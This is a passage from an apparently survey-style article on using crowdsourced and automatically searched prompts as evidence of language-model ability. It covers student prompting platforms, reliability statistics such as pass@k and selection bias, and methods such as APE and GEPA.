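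Collecting many prompts from the same person adds little variety, because one person's attempts resemble each other. The best evidence comes from *ArtWhisperer* (Vodrahalli and Zou, 2024), which introduced an online game where players write prompts to make an image model reproduce a given picture. Players mostly made small changes to their previous prompt, even when their first one had scored badly. One player's prompts for a picture were much more alike than prompts drawn at random from everyone who tried it. A platform that wants more variety should therefore recruit more people before it asks the same people for more attempts.

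### Varied wording and success

Santy and colleagues found a significant correlation between the lexical diversity of instructions and whether people solved the problem. Lexical diversity is the variety of words in a text. The simplest measure of it is the type-token ratio:

type-token ratio = number of different words / total number of words

Suppose two contributors want a model to count the words in a list, and each sends three prompts:

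| Attempt | First contributor | Second contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count the words in the list. | Count the words in the list. |
| 2 | Count the words in this list. | Number every item, giving the total. |
| 3 | Count all words in this list. | Write a program to do it. |

Both contributors wrote 18 words. The first used seven different words (count, the, words, in, list, this, all), a ratio of 7/18 = 0.39. The second used 16, a ratio of 0.89. In this case the ratio reflects a real difference, since the second contributor tried three methods and the first tried one.

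But the ratio also depends on how much a person writes. If the second contributor sent the same three prompts again, the total would double while the number of different words stayed at 16, and the ratio would fall to 0.44. A third contributor who solves the task with "Count the words in the list" and stops would have a ratio of 5/6, or 0.83, after trying only one idea. People who succeed early write less, so they tend to get a high ratio. Counting the different words has the opposite bias, since people who keep failing go on adding new ones. The abstract doesn't name the measure that Santy and colleagues used, so it is unclear whether either bias affected their result.

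Even a measure that corrects for length would not rule out other explanations. Someone who understands a physics problem well can describe it in several ways and is also more likely to notice what the model got wrong. If knowledge produces both the varied wording and the success, telling a less knowledgeable person to vary their wording would achieve little.

Researchers could settle the matter with an experiment that tells a random half of the participants to write every prompt from scratch and the rest to revise their last one, then compares how many problems each half solves. They could also change the words of existing prompts and run them again. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did the latter to find out why beginning programmers struggle to get working code from language models. It considered two hypotheses, that the students lack technical vocabulary and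 that they don't realise how much information the model needs, and found more support for the second. This is a reason to doubt that richer wording by itself explains LeetPrompt's correlation.

Santy and colleagues conclude that evaluations of language models need diverse instructions. This is good advice even if diversity doesn't cause success, because more than one wording can work. In Vodrahalli and Zou's game, players' average score rose from 51.9 to 70.3 out of 100 as they improved their prompts, but different players' prompts did not become noticeably more alike.

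### Problems shown as pictures

Promptly presents problems as pictures so that students have to describe the task in their own words. If the problems were written out, students would copy the text into their prompts. A hundred students would then send the same prompt, and the collection would be no better than a benchmark with one template.

The drawback is that a student can fail by misreading the picture. One student complained that the problem involving judges "seemed unnecessarily unclear". Some tasks are also hard to draw. Denny and colleagues give the example of sorting a list alphabetically, which takes a few words to explain but is difficult to show without any. Students less fluent in English may understand a problem and still have trouble describing it. Promptly's log is therefore good evidence of how often beginners at one university get working code from a picture, but it doesn't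 separate their ability to see the pattern, their ability to describe it, and the model's ability to write the program.

Published success rates also need careful reading. In a second, more advanced course, Denny and colleagues report that 99% of the students who tried the third problem solved it. But students could try a problem only after solving the one before. Of the 182 students who started, 136 solved the first problem, 121 the second and 114 the third, or 63% of those who started. If all 182 had tried the third problem, the success rate would probably have been between 63% and 99%, since some students left after solving a problem and might well have solved the next one. Taking part was optional, and the 182 were only 41% of the students enrolled.

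Promptly runs each prompt once, so the log can't show how reliable a successful prompt is. Denny and colleagues suggest that a future version could run each prompt several times and reward students whose prompts work consistently.

### Conversations and edited code

Each prompt on Promptly must be complete in itself, but people often prefer to explain a task bit by bit. When graduate students used ChatGPT directly in an April 2023 pilot, many opened with a greeting or an incomplete request and then corrected the code over several messages. *Prompt Programming* (Pădurean, Denny and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor to Promptly that allows such conversations and reports its use in a C programming course with 1,031 students. In each of three weekly labs, 96 or 97% of participating students solved the required number of problems.

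In a conversation, the model receives all the earlier messages along with the new one. A final message such as "fix the second function" is useless on its own, so anyone repeating the attempt needs the whole exchange, including the model's earlier replies.

The new platform also runs the tests only when the student asks. Students ran the code after roughly 65 to 70% of the replies that contained code, and they were much more likely to run correct code than faulty code. A success rate based only on those runs would overstate the model's performance. Pădurean and colleagues avoided this by checking all the generated code, including code the students never ran.

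The platform can also log a failure when the model's code is correct, because it runs only the latest block of code and some problems require several functions that work together. One student got three functions from the model in one message and a fourth in the next, then had to ask for all four again in a single reply. Until then, running the latest block would have produced an error even if every function was correct.

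Researchers have since changed the platform in ways that affect what a pass or a failure means. In the version used for *Interleaving Natural Language Prompting with Code Editing for Solving Programming Tasks* (2025), students can edit the model's code before they run it, so a pass may be the student's own work. For *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), the researchers had the platform replace some correct programs with faulty ones to see how students would respond, so a failure in that log may not be due to the prompt or the model. *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches when Solving Natural Language Programming* (2026) used a version without editing, so the code that passes is still the model's.

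Both 2026 studies used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Their logs are useful for studying how students prompt but are poor evidence of what current models can do.

### A picture as the target

Players of ArtWhisperer see a target image and write one prompt for what the picture should contain and another for what it should leave out. The image model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, generates a picture, and the player gets a score from 0 to 100 for how closely it matches the target. Between March and May 2023, about 2,250 players made 51,026 attempts at 191 targets.

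A score shows partial progress, unlike a pass or fail. Vodrahalli and Zou also fixed the random seed, the number that controls the randomness in image generation, so the same prompt always gives the same picture. Any change in a player's score must therefore come from the new wording. On average, 49% of changes to a prompt raised the score, 10% left it about the same, and the rest lowered it.

From these sequences they estimate how many prompts a typical player needs to reach a score above 80. They sort scores into five bands and count how often players move from each band to each other band with their next prompt. A simplified case with three bands shows the idea. Suppose that a player in the low band has a 50% chance of staying there with the next prompt, a 40% chance of moving to the middle band and a 10% chance of reaching the top. From the middle band, the chances are 20% for low, 50%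 for middle and 30% for top. If L and M are the expected numbers of further prompts from the low and middle bands, then

L = 1 + 0.5L + 0.4M

M = 1 + 0.2L + 0.5M

The solution is L = 5.3 and M = 4.1. This method uses the attempts of players who gave up, which an average over successful players would leave out. However, it assumes that a player's chances depend only on the latest score. Someone who has been stuck at 50 for fifteen attempts probably has worse chances than someone who scored 50 on their first prompt.

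By this measure, players needed fewer prompts for photographs of cities, nature and famous landmarks than for fantasy pictures and art. Vodrahalli and Zou suggest that the model had seen more real photographs in training, and that many players may not have known the artists and styles named in the original prompts. The log doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the players' knowledge.

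The checker is also imperfect. It compares the two pictures using vectors from another AI model. When 140 paid players rated their own pictures, the correlation between their ratings and the checker's scores was 0.58. The comparison between types of picture stayed mostly the same when the players' ratings were used instead of the scores, so it doesn't depend heavily on the checker. But a player may still be unhappy with a picture that scores high.

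For each target, the researchers tried 50 seeds and kept the one that brought the model closest to the target, because some targets would otherwise have been out of reach. The scores therefore don't show how well the model would do with an arbitrary seed. To protect privacy, the researchers also did not track players from one day to the next, so nobody can use the public game's data to test whether people improve over weeks of practice.

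### Shared prompts without a common checker

In Wordflow, people choose their own tasks instead of all working on the same one. *WORDFLOW* (Wang, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a text editor in which people save prompts for everyday jobs such as proofreading or translation and run them on their own text. They can also publish a prompt for others to run, copy, change and publish again. In an invented example, a manager finds a shared prompt for translating English into Japanese. The model translates "break the ice" literally, so she adds a sentence to the prompt saying that her text is for corporate communications, gets a suitable translation, and shares the new version.

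The shared prompts show which tasks people thought were worth writing a prompt for, and successive versions could show how people adapt each other's work. They don't show how often a prompt succeeds, because users run it on different texts, often with different models, and the results aren't graded. Private prompts stay in users' browsers, so most failed drafts never reach the collection. Wang and colleagues planned a study of usage logs but had not done it when they published.

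Wordflow counts how often people run each shared prompt, and users can sort the list by that number. A high count is weak evidence of quality, because newcomers see and run the prompts at the top of the list first. Users can also accept or reject each change the model makes to their text. A record of those choices would be a better sign of whether a prompt works, although people sometimes accept changes that are wrong.

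Sharing probably helps people find better prompts, since they can start from someone else's best attempt, but it also makes the prompts less independent. If fifty students on Promptly write similar prompts, they have mostly done so separately, whereas fifty similar prompts on Wordflow may all be copies of one. A platform could preserve some independence and still let people learn from each other by hiding other people's prompts until a contributor has made a few attempts alone.

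## When a successful prompt is evidence about the model

Some successes in a platform's log are poor evidence of what the model can do. The model may have passed the check by luck. Someone may have picked the prompt because it scored best on one set of questions, in which case its score is probably too high. Or the contributor may have written the solution into the prompt, so that the model only had to copy it. Researchers can check for luck by rerunning the prompt, and they can test it on new questions to see how much of its score came from being picked. To find out whether a prompt contains the solution, they can change the inputs, give the prompt to a weaker model or remove the part that looks like a hint.

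### How often students' prompts worked again

For *STUDENTEVAL*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) collected prompts from 80 students at three American colleges who had taken only one programming course. Each student worked on about eight of 48 short Python problems. For each problem, they saw a function's name and inputs, and three or four tests with their expected results. They then described the function in English, and the platform sent the description, name and inputs to Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code at the time. The rest worked as on Promptly, except that students could give up on a problem and move to the next. The students wrote 1,749 prompts, an average of 36 per problem.

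Codex had produced working code for every problem from an expert's description, so a student's failure did not mean that the problem was beyond the model. The students' first prompts passed in 187 of 637 cases, and by the end the students had solved 372 (58%).

The researchers then reran the first and last prompts 200 times each on other models, leaving out the prompts in between, which had all failed. The final version of the study (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) covers twelve models. For that version, two experienced teachers read the failed prompts, and the researchers removed 74 whose writers had misunderstood the problem. The table shows average success rates for three of the models, with 1, 15.5 and 34 billion parameters. The prompt counts and lengths are from before those 74 were removed.

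| Group of prompts | Prompts | Average words | StarCoderBase-1B | StarCoderBase | Code Llama 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, failed | 450 | 28.8 | 2.0% | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| First attempt, passed | 187 | 28.8 | 24.9% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Last attempt, failed | 205 | 35.9 | 1.4% | 7.7% | 11.7% |
| Last attempt, passed | 185 | 37.8 | 13.0% | 51.7% | 64.7% |

These models are now long out of date. On the largest of them, prompts that had passed once with Codex passed 65 to 74% of the time, and prompts that had failed passed about 12% of the time. One recorded result is quite good evidence of whether a prompt works, but well short of proof. Prompts that passed on a later attempt were less reliable than prompts that passed on the first. Luck would produce this pattern, since a student who tries six times has six chances of a lucky pass. But students probably also needed more attempts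 on the harder problems, where any prompt is less reliable.

Babe and colleagues call a successful prompt unreliable if it passes in fewer than 20% of reruns. They report that nearly 10% of successful prompts were unreliable on smaller models and less than 3% on larger ones. The 10% looks too low for the weakest model, StarCoderBase-1B, which averaged a 13% pass rate on the prompts that had passed on a later attempt. If more than 65% of those prompts had passed in at least 20% of reruns, the average would have been above 13%, so at least 35% of them must have been unreliable.

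The rerun results also reflect both luck and differences between models. The prompts had passed with Codex, so a prompt may have done badly later because the new model was weaker. To measure luck alone, researchers have to rerun a prompt on the model that produced the recorded success.

Unlucky failures were rarer. One prompt with GPT-3.5-Turbo and two with StarCoderBase failed for the student but passed in more than 80% of reruns.

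Even a prompt that is clear to a human reader can be unreliable. One problem asks for a function that capitalises every other letter of each word. A student explained that the capitals start with the first letter if the word has an odd number of letters and with the second if it has an even number, and Codex wrote a correct function on the first try. When Babe and colleagues gave the same prompt to StarCoderBase repeatedly, it wrote at least seven different functions. There may have been more, because the researchers counted functions as different only if their outputs differed on the test inputs, and functions that agree on a few inputs may still differ on others.

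### How many tries a success took

The usual measure of success over several tries is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs passes. If a tester runs a prompt n times and c of the runs pass, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs that all failed. The fraction is therefore the chance that k runs picked at random from the record are all failures. For a prompt that passed 40 of 200 runs, with k = 5,

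C(160, 5) / C(200, 5) = (160 × 159 × 158 × 157 × 156) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) = 0.32

so pass@5 is about 0.68. A prompt that fails four times out of five will usually pass at least once in five tries. The chance that all five runs pass is only about 0.03%.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced this formula, warns against the shortcut 1 − (1 − c/n)^k because it is too low on average when there are few runs. If the true success rate is 20%, the true value is 0.67, but the shortcut averages 0.52 with five runs. With 200 runs it gives 0.67, which is close enough.

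The number of runs matters for simple success rates too. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), most developers of code-writing models report pass@1, the fraction of runs that succeed (c/n), but they use very different numbers of runs (n). StarCoder's developers made 200 runs per problem for open models and 20 for models they accessed through an API. For a single problem with a 20% success rate, the standard error is about 3 percentage points with 200 runs and 9 with 20.

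Crowdsourcing increases the number of tries. Suppose 100 contributors each send one prompt, and each prompt has a 1% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If one does, the log will show a solved problem and a winning prompt, even though that prompt would fail 99 times out of 100. Participants in LeetPrompt submitted an average of 118 instructions for each of its ten problems and solved all ten. If each instruction had only a 3% chance of passing, they would still have solved all ten about three quarters of the time.

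A success rate of 1% can matter to a risk assessor if an attacker would recognise a correct output. It isn't evidence of the model's ability if guessing would do better, as it would on a multiple-choice question.

When researchers rerun the winning prompt, they should leave the original success out of the count, since they picked the prompt because of it. If the prompt passes 20 times out of 20, its true success rate is very likely above 86%, because a prompt with a rate of 86% would pass all 20 only about 5% of the time. Twenty failures are less conclusive, because a prompt with a 1% success rate could have produced the original success and would still fail 20 times in a row 82% of the time.

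Reruns are still necessary when the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, is set to zero. Meincke and colleagues used that setting for their 100 repetitions per question and still got inconsistent answers from GPT-4o. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found the same with agents that repair software. They collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses (software that gives a model tools and repeated turns). The score from one run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. A reported improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise.

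Agents take many steps, and a small early difference can change everything that follows. In an expense reimbursement task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in business software, the best runs of an Opus model and a Qwen model both scored 0.80, but Qwen's scores varied so much between runs that its best was not reproducible. If a platform kept only the best run, the two models would look equally good on this task.

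### The best of fifty prompts

Suppose 50 people each write a prompt for the same task, and researchers test every prompt on 100 questions. Suppose also that all the prompts are equally good, with a true accuracy of 60%. Their scores will still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points. The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about

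60 + 2.25 × 4.9 = 71%

The extra 11 points come entirely from picking the highest score. The errors of real prompts are not independent, because a hard question is hard for most prompts. If half the variance in the scores is common to all 50 prompts, the winner's expected score falls to about 68%.

If some prompts really are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, estimate that part with a formula from animal breeding. When the errors are independent, it is

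real share of the lead = variance of true accuracy / (variance of true accuracy + variance of noise)

If the true accuracies vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, the same as the noise, half of the winner's lead over the average is real. The winner will then score about 76% and have a true accuracy of about 68%.

Hu and Tang measured how much an instruction's score is inflated when the same questions are used to choose it and to score it. They had small models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite if it scored better, and compared the final scores with scores on 600 separate questions. The final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than those on the separate questions when the models chose between rewrites using 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when they used 256. In a further test, Qwen3.5-4B started with an instruction that was already good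 and chose between rewrites using 16 questions. Its scores on those questions rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while its accuracy on the 600 separate questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. People who pick the best of many human prompts using a small set of questions face the same problem.

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one half of the questions and report its score on the other half. With 200 questions, researchers would test all 50 prompts on the first 100 and run only the winner on the rest. If all the prompts have a true accuracy of 60%, the winner will score about 71% on the first half and 60% on the second. The split is necessary even though prompting doesn't train the model on the test questions. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias comes from using the same data to choose a prompt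 and to measure it. Researchers also have to avoid picking another prompt after they see the second score.

Rerunning the winning prompt on the original questions is not enough, because a prompt that happens to suit those questions will do well on them every time. Meincke and colleagues found that changing "Please" to "I order" shifted GPT-4o's success rate on single questions by up to 60 points in either direction. With 100 runs per wording, a shift that large can't be luck. But the differences balanced out over the whole set of questions, so testing the wordings on one of those questions would not have shown which was better overall.

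The result of a single split depends on which questions land in which half. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tried repeated splits on mathematics and law questions with eleven open models. In one method, they split the questions at random ten times, picked the best prompt on one half each time, and averaged the winners' scores on the other half. The results were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower on average than the best prompt's score on all the questions.

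Zhang and colleagues give a higher estimate of the error from reporting the best score, about 1 to 3 points. However, they measure it against a value close to the average over all the candidate prompts, in which a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 30%. The 1 to 3 points therefore include real differences in quality between the prompts.

Even a small set of unused questions can help. Hu and Tang found that 64 of them removed the average bias in the reported improvement, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. They estimate that detecting an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

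### Missing information

In one StudentEval problem, a function adds up a grocery bill and applies sales tax. A student described the calculation correctly, but the program failed because one test expected 15.44 and the exact result was 15.4401. The student added a sentence about shortening the number to two decimal places, and the next program passed.

Lucchetti and colleagues call such pieces of information clues. Experienced teachers listed the clues for each of 33 StudentEval problems and marked which ones each prompt contained. Final prompts succeeded 86% of the time if they contained every clue and 40% if at least one was missing. Students who got stuck often kept rewording what they had already written. When a student's edits led back to an earlier wrong result, the student solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% otherwise.

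Wording mattered much less. The researchers tried 65 ways of replacing technical terms in the prompts with other words that students use, and ran the prompts on two Llama 3.1 models. Correcting students' loose terms produced no reliable improvement. Replacing correct terms sometimes made the results worse. For example, changing "return" to "print" asks the program to display a result when the tests need it to hand the result back.

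The evidence about wording is stronger than the evidence about clues, because the researchers changed the words and kept everything else the same. They did not add missing clues to failed prompts to see whether the prompts would then pass. The teachers also drew up the lists partly from what successful prompts contained, so some of the link between clues and success comes from how the lists were made.

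Later studies partly support the finding, but none repeats the experiment. Alfageeh, Kazemi Zarkouei and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompts to Propositions*, used GPT-4 to break 1,872 Promptly prompts from 203 students into separate requirements. Successful and unsuccessful attempts contained similar numbers of requirements. This need not contradict Lucchetti and colleagues, because a prompt can state five requirements and still omit a sixth that the program needs. Promptly also encouraged students to shorten their prompts after solving a problem, which may have reduced the count for successful attempts.

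*Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches when Solving Natural Language Programming* comes closest to a replication. In a course where more than 900 students took part, its researchers marked what was missing from 1,286 failed first prompts. Omissions were the most common mistake. Depending on the problem, 63 to 94% of these prompts didn't state what type of value the function should return. But the researchers didn't mark successful prompts, which may have had the same gaps. They also counted missing argument names as mistakes, even though the checker didn't require them. The number of mistakes in a failed prompt had little or no relation to how many messages the student sent afterward.

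If a prompt leaves out something the task requires, such as rounding, its failure is weak evidence against the model, because a human programmer given the same prompt couldn't have known about the requirement either.

### Solutions inside prompts

When a prompt lacks a clue and the program passes anyway, the missing information may have come from somewhere else. Lucchetti and colleagues read the StudentEval prompts where this happened and found that in most of them, the student had typed in the answers to the tests, the function's name supplied the clue, or an inaccurate description happened to produce correct code.

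Students could see the tests, so they could easily type the answers into their prompts. For the grocery bill, a prompt could tell the model to return 15.44 for the first list, 14.43 for the second and 10.5 for the third. Changing the input exposes this trick, as with the prompt that told a model to output 57 whatever the question. A platform should therefore also test the program on inputs that contributors haven't seen. One hidden test might be two packets of tea at 2.00 each with 10% tax, for which the right answer, 4.40, appears nowhere in the prompt.

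Testing on hidden inputs doesn't catch a prompt that contains a general method. Another StudentEval problem turns a list of numbers into words, with 0 for A, 1 for B and so on, and starts a new word at each −1. One student told the model to go through the list, add the matching letter to a string, add a space for each −1, and split the string at the spaces. That prompt passed in 80% of reruns. Another student gave less of the method, and that prompt never passed. The step-by-step prompt is good evidence that the model can turn a method into code, but it doesn't show that the model can find the method. So whether a prompt gives away the solution depends on what the researchers want to claim.

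Running the same prompt on a much weaker model can help show how much of the solution the prompt supplies. If the weaker model fails with a plain statement of the task but passes with the contributor's prompt, the prompt is probably supplying most of the solution. The stronger model's success with that prompt is then poor evidence that the stronger model could do the task alone. The plain statement is needed for comparison because the weaker model may be able to do the task without the contributor's prompt.

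By this test, StudentEval's prompts usually left much of the solution for the model to work out. Prompts that had succeeded on a student's second or later attempt passed 65% of the time on the largest Code Llama but only 13% of the time on the smallest StarCoderBase. A weaker model's failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to follow a long list of steps even if they amount to a complete solution.

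The most direct test is to run the prompt with and without the suspected hint. If the success rate drops from 90% to 10% without it, the model needed the hint. Babe and colleagues went further when they checked their problems, removing the whole description and giving Codex only the function's name and inputs. Codex wrote a correct program 5% of the time on average, but 92.5% of the time for a function named exp. A student's success on that problem is almost no evidence about the student's description, because the name and inputs that the platform added were nearly enough by themselves.

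Researchers removing hints must be careful not to remove part of the task. The rule about two decimal places is a requirement, and a prompt without it should fail. The instruction to build a string and split it at the spaces is a hint, because a good programmer could work it out from a description of the result.

### What to report with a successful prompt

A published prompt and its score are not enough for readers to check for any of these problems. They also need:

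1. The number of attempts, including the failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises storing the outcome of every attempt next to the task it belongs to, so that others can calculate success rates for themselves.
2. The number of contributors, and how many attempts each of them made.
3. The results of rerunning the winning prompt, without the original success, along with the model version and settings.
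4. The score on questions that played no part in choosing the prompt, with its standard error, as Hu and Tang also recommend.
5. What the prompt supplied beyond the task itself, including any text from the platform, and the score without it.

A report on an invented study might say that 40 contributors made 620 attempts, with no more than 20 each. The best prompt scored 74% on the 150 questions used to choose it and 66% on 300 others, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Three more runs on those 300 questions gave 65, 66 and 67%. One sentence of the prompt named a method for solving the problems, and without that sentence the score was 41%. Readers could conclude that the model gets about two thirds of such questions right when the prompt names the method, and fewer than half when it does not.

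## Whether software can replace people in the search for prompts

Automatic prompt search uses software to propose, test and improve prompts. When a task has a reliable checker, the software often finds a better prompt than the one people started with, so it is a good way to test whether any prompt can get a model to do the task. It provides little evidence about how often ordinary users succeed, because they don't write the prompts it finds. Most of this software needs a person to define the task first, although some programs now invent tasks as well.

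### How the search works

Most methods use some version of the following loop, which *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (2025) sets out in general form:

1. A person or a model writes one or more candidate prompts.
2. The software runs each candidate on a development set, which is a collection of items with known answers, and a checker scores the outputs.
3. The software keeps the best candidates, and a model writes variations of them.
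4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the scores stop improving or the budget runs out.
5. Researchers test the winner on items that the search never used, because its winning score is partly luck.

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* introduced a method of this kind called Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) and tested it on 24 simple language tasks, such as turning nouns into plurals. APE gives a language model five examples, such as "cat" paired with "cats", and prompts it to infer the instruction. The model writes 50 candidate instructions, and the target model follows each one on a few training examples. APE drops the candidates with the fewest correct answers, tests the rest on more examples, and returns the one with the highest score. It can also generate variations of the best candidates, but this added little, so the researchers usually left it out.

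Text-davinci-002 both wrote and followed the instructions. On test items, APE's instructions did at least as well as human ones on all 24 tasks. Averaged over the middle half of the results, APE scored 0.810 and the human instructions scored 0.749. APE also matched or beat the default human instruction on 17 of 21 BIG-bench tasks.

The "human-level" in the title refers to these human instructions. Those for the 24 tasks came with the dataset, and people had checked them for correctness but not for how well they worked on this model. The study therefore compared the best of 50 tested candidates with one untuned description. It doesn't show that APE would beat a person who could also test 50 prompts.

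### What later methods added

APE's variations are rewordings, which don't help much if the prompt lacks a piece of information. In 2023, ProTeGi, also called APO, used a model to examine the failed items, criticise the prompt and revise it. In *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*, Ye, Axmed and colleagues (2023) gave the revising model more guidance. The instructions in their method, PE2, include a detailed explanation of the job and questions about each failed item, such as whether the prompt describes the task correctly.

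"Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer" compared the methods on MultiArith, the school arithmetic benchmark, with GPT-4 revising the prompts and text-davinci-003 solving the problems. Each search began with "Let's think step by step", which scored 86.0%, and ran for three rounds. Rewording alone and APO both reached 88.5%, and PE2 reached 92.3%. The differences were smaller on GSM8K, where the starting prompt scored 60.9% and PE2 reached 64.0%.

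A search that always keeps the highest-scoring prompts may end up with many versions of one idea. *Diverse Prompts* (Santos, Julia and Nascimento, 2025) avoided this by sorting prompts into a grid by features such as the number of worked examples and the number of reasoning steps they ask for. The software keeps the best prompt in each cell, even if prompts in other cells score higher. The method was tested with four small models on seven tasks. In 21 of these 28 tests, it filled more than 60% of the cells with prompts scoring above 55%, while random search did so in six.

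However, the 55% threshold is low. Six of the seven tasks have two possible answers, and a model that guesses on 50 items will score above 55% about a quarter of the time. The researchers also limited each answer to three tokens, so a model prompted for ten reasoning steps couldn't write them out. The study shows that software can produce prompts with varied structures, but it is weak evidence that those prompts lead models to solve tasks in different ways.

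*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combined variety with feedback. A model reads the full record of a prompt's runs on a few items, including the reasoning and any error messages, and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on those items, GEPA tests it on the whole development set and adds it to a pool of prompts.

GEPA chooses which prompt to rewrite next using each prompt's results on individual items. Suppose prompt A solves items 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves items 1 and 2, and prompt C solves only item 4. A search that went by average score would always rewrite A. GEPA drops B, because A solves everything that B does, but keeps C, because no other prompt solves item 4. It then picks A with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4, in proportion to the number of items on which each is best. With Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4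 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best prompt.

On six benchmarks, GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 53.0 with its starting prompts, 58.7 with prompts from an earlier method called MIPROv2, and 65.2 with prompts from GEPA. The starting prompts were very plain, so there was a lot to improve. One only told the model to produce a search query from a question and a summary.

How much GEPA helps depends on what the starting prompt lacks and whether the model needs it. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday interactions between people and robots, used GEPA on two models. GEPA helped the model that often failed to use the command for speaking its replies aloud, but not the one that already used its commands.

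### People and software on the same task

Santy and colleagues reported in 2023 that none of the automatic methods they tried solved all ten LeetPrompt problems, although people did. People also used a wider range of strategies. The abstract doesn't name the methods, but few were available at the time. APE and ProTeGi already existed. AutoPrompt (2020) also existed, but it needs access to a model's internal calculations, which OpenAI doesn't provide for GPT-4. The later methods in the history in *KISS Sorcar* (2026), such as MIPROv2 and TextGrad, were not yet available, and neither was GEPA.

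The result is therefore about early software. The abstract also doesn't give the number of attempts the software had, which may have been fewer than people had. A fair rerun would give a current method the same number of attempts and the same feedback as people.

Agrawal and colleagues tried something similar to LeetPrompt when they ran GEPA directly on the problems they wanted to solve. They had GPT-4o write fast code for an AMD chip. The code used 4.3% of the chip's vector capacity on average when GPT-4o could revise it up to ten times, and 30.5% with GEPA. There were no unseen test items, but if the code really runs that fast, that is enough to show that some prompt works.

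In *The Prompt Report* (2024), the lead author, who wrote a widely used prompting guide, developed a prompt for finding signs of entrapment, a feeling linked to suicide risk, in online posts. The expert spent about 20 hours on 47 steps, using 121 labelled development posts. The best prompt reached an F1 score of 0.53 on those posts. F1 combines precision (how many of the flagged posts were correct) with recall (how many of the relevant posts the model flagged). DSPy, a toolkit for automatic prompt search, then ran 16 rounds with the same development posts. Its best prompt scored 0.548 on 100 unseen posts, well above the expert's prompts on the same unseen posts. The comparison covers only one expert and one task, and both scores are low.

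In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), whether people or software improved a prompt more depended on the model. People expanded a one-line prompt to about ten lines, and the optimizer MIPRO expanded it to about forty. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the human version improved F1 by 0.09 with or without reasoning. MIPRO's version improved it by 0.24 without reasoning and by 0.02 with it.

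*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with newer models. It covers a one-line prompt, a prompt that a person wrote following standard advice, the output of GEPA, and the output of SkillOpt, which edits a page of guidance for the model. The benchmarks included HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. The HotpotQA score gives credit for partly correct answers. All scores come from items that the searches didn't use.

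| Prompt | HotpotQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | HotpotQA, Qwen3.8-27B | MATH-500, DeepSeek V4 Flash | MATH-500, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 81.5 | 82.2 | 85.2 | 82.8 |
| Person | 79.4 | 79.7 | 87.2 | 86.8 |
| GEPA | 80.9 | 82.2 | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| SkillOpt | 75.3 | 78.9 | 85.6 | 86.4 |

On MATH-500, GEPA beat the person by nine questions out of 250 with each model. For DeepSeek, the gain over the one-line prompt came mainly from putting answers in the form the checker required, such as exact values instead of decimals. On HotpotQA, nothing beat the one-line prompt, and GEPA's search for a better one for Qwen returned it unchanged.

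The person wrote one prompt, which the researchers used unchanged, while each GEPA search scored between 430 and 1,220 outputs. In a pilot, the researchers started both programs from a prompt that someone had already tuned by hand, and neither improved it. GEPA's lead on MATH-500 may therefore reflect the testing and revising that the person didn't do. More generally, *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that few studies compare prompting methods under identical conditions.

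A prompt found by search may also work well only on the model used in the search. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) reports that a GEPA prompt for DeepSeek-V3.2 brought that model to 100% on a set of algebra problems. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, handwritten prompts did better than the GEPA prompt on both algebra and science questions. Some of these differences may be luck, because the scores move in steps of 2.8 points, which suggests only about 36 questions per set. Prompts transferred better in tests by Agrawal and colleagues, where GEPA prompts developed on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. A fair comparison of two models' best performance should still include a separate search for each.

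### Costs, checkers and blind spots

Using software to find prompts usually costs less than paying an expert, but the prompts it finds can cost more to use. GEPA's MATH-500 prompt for Qwen increased the total text per answer by 63%, mostly because the prompt was long. Companies also seem to value control over their prompts. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 53 AI agents in use and found that 9% had prompts from automatic search, while people wrote the prompts for 79%, sometimes with a model's help.

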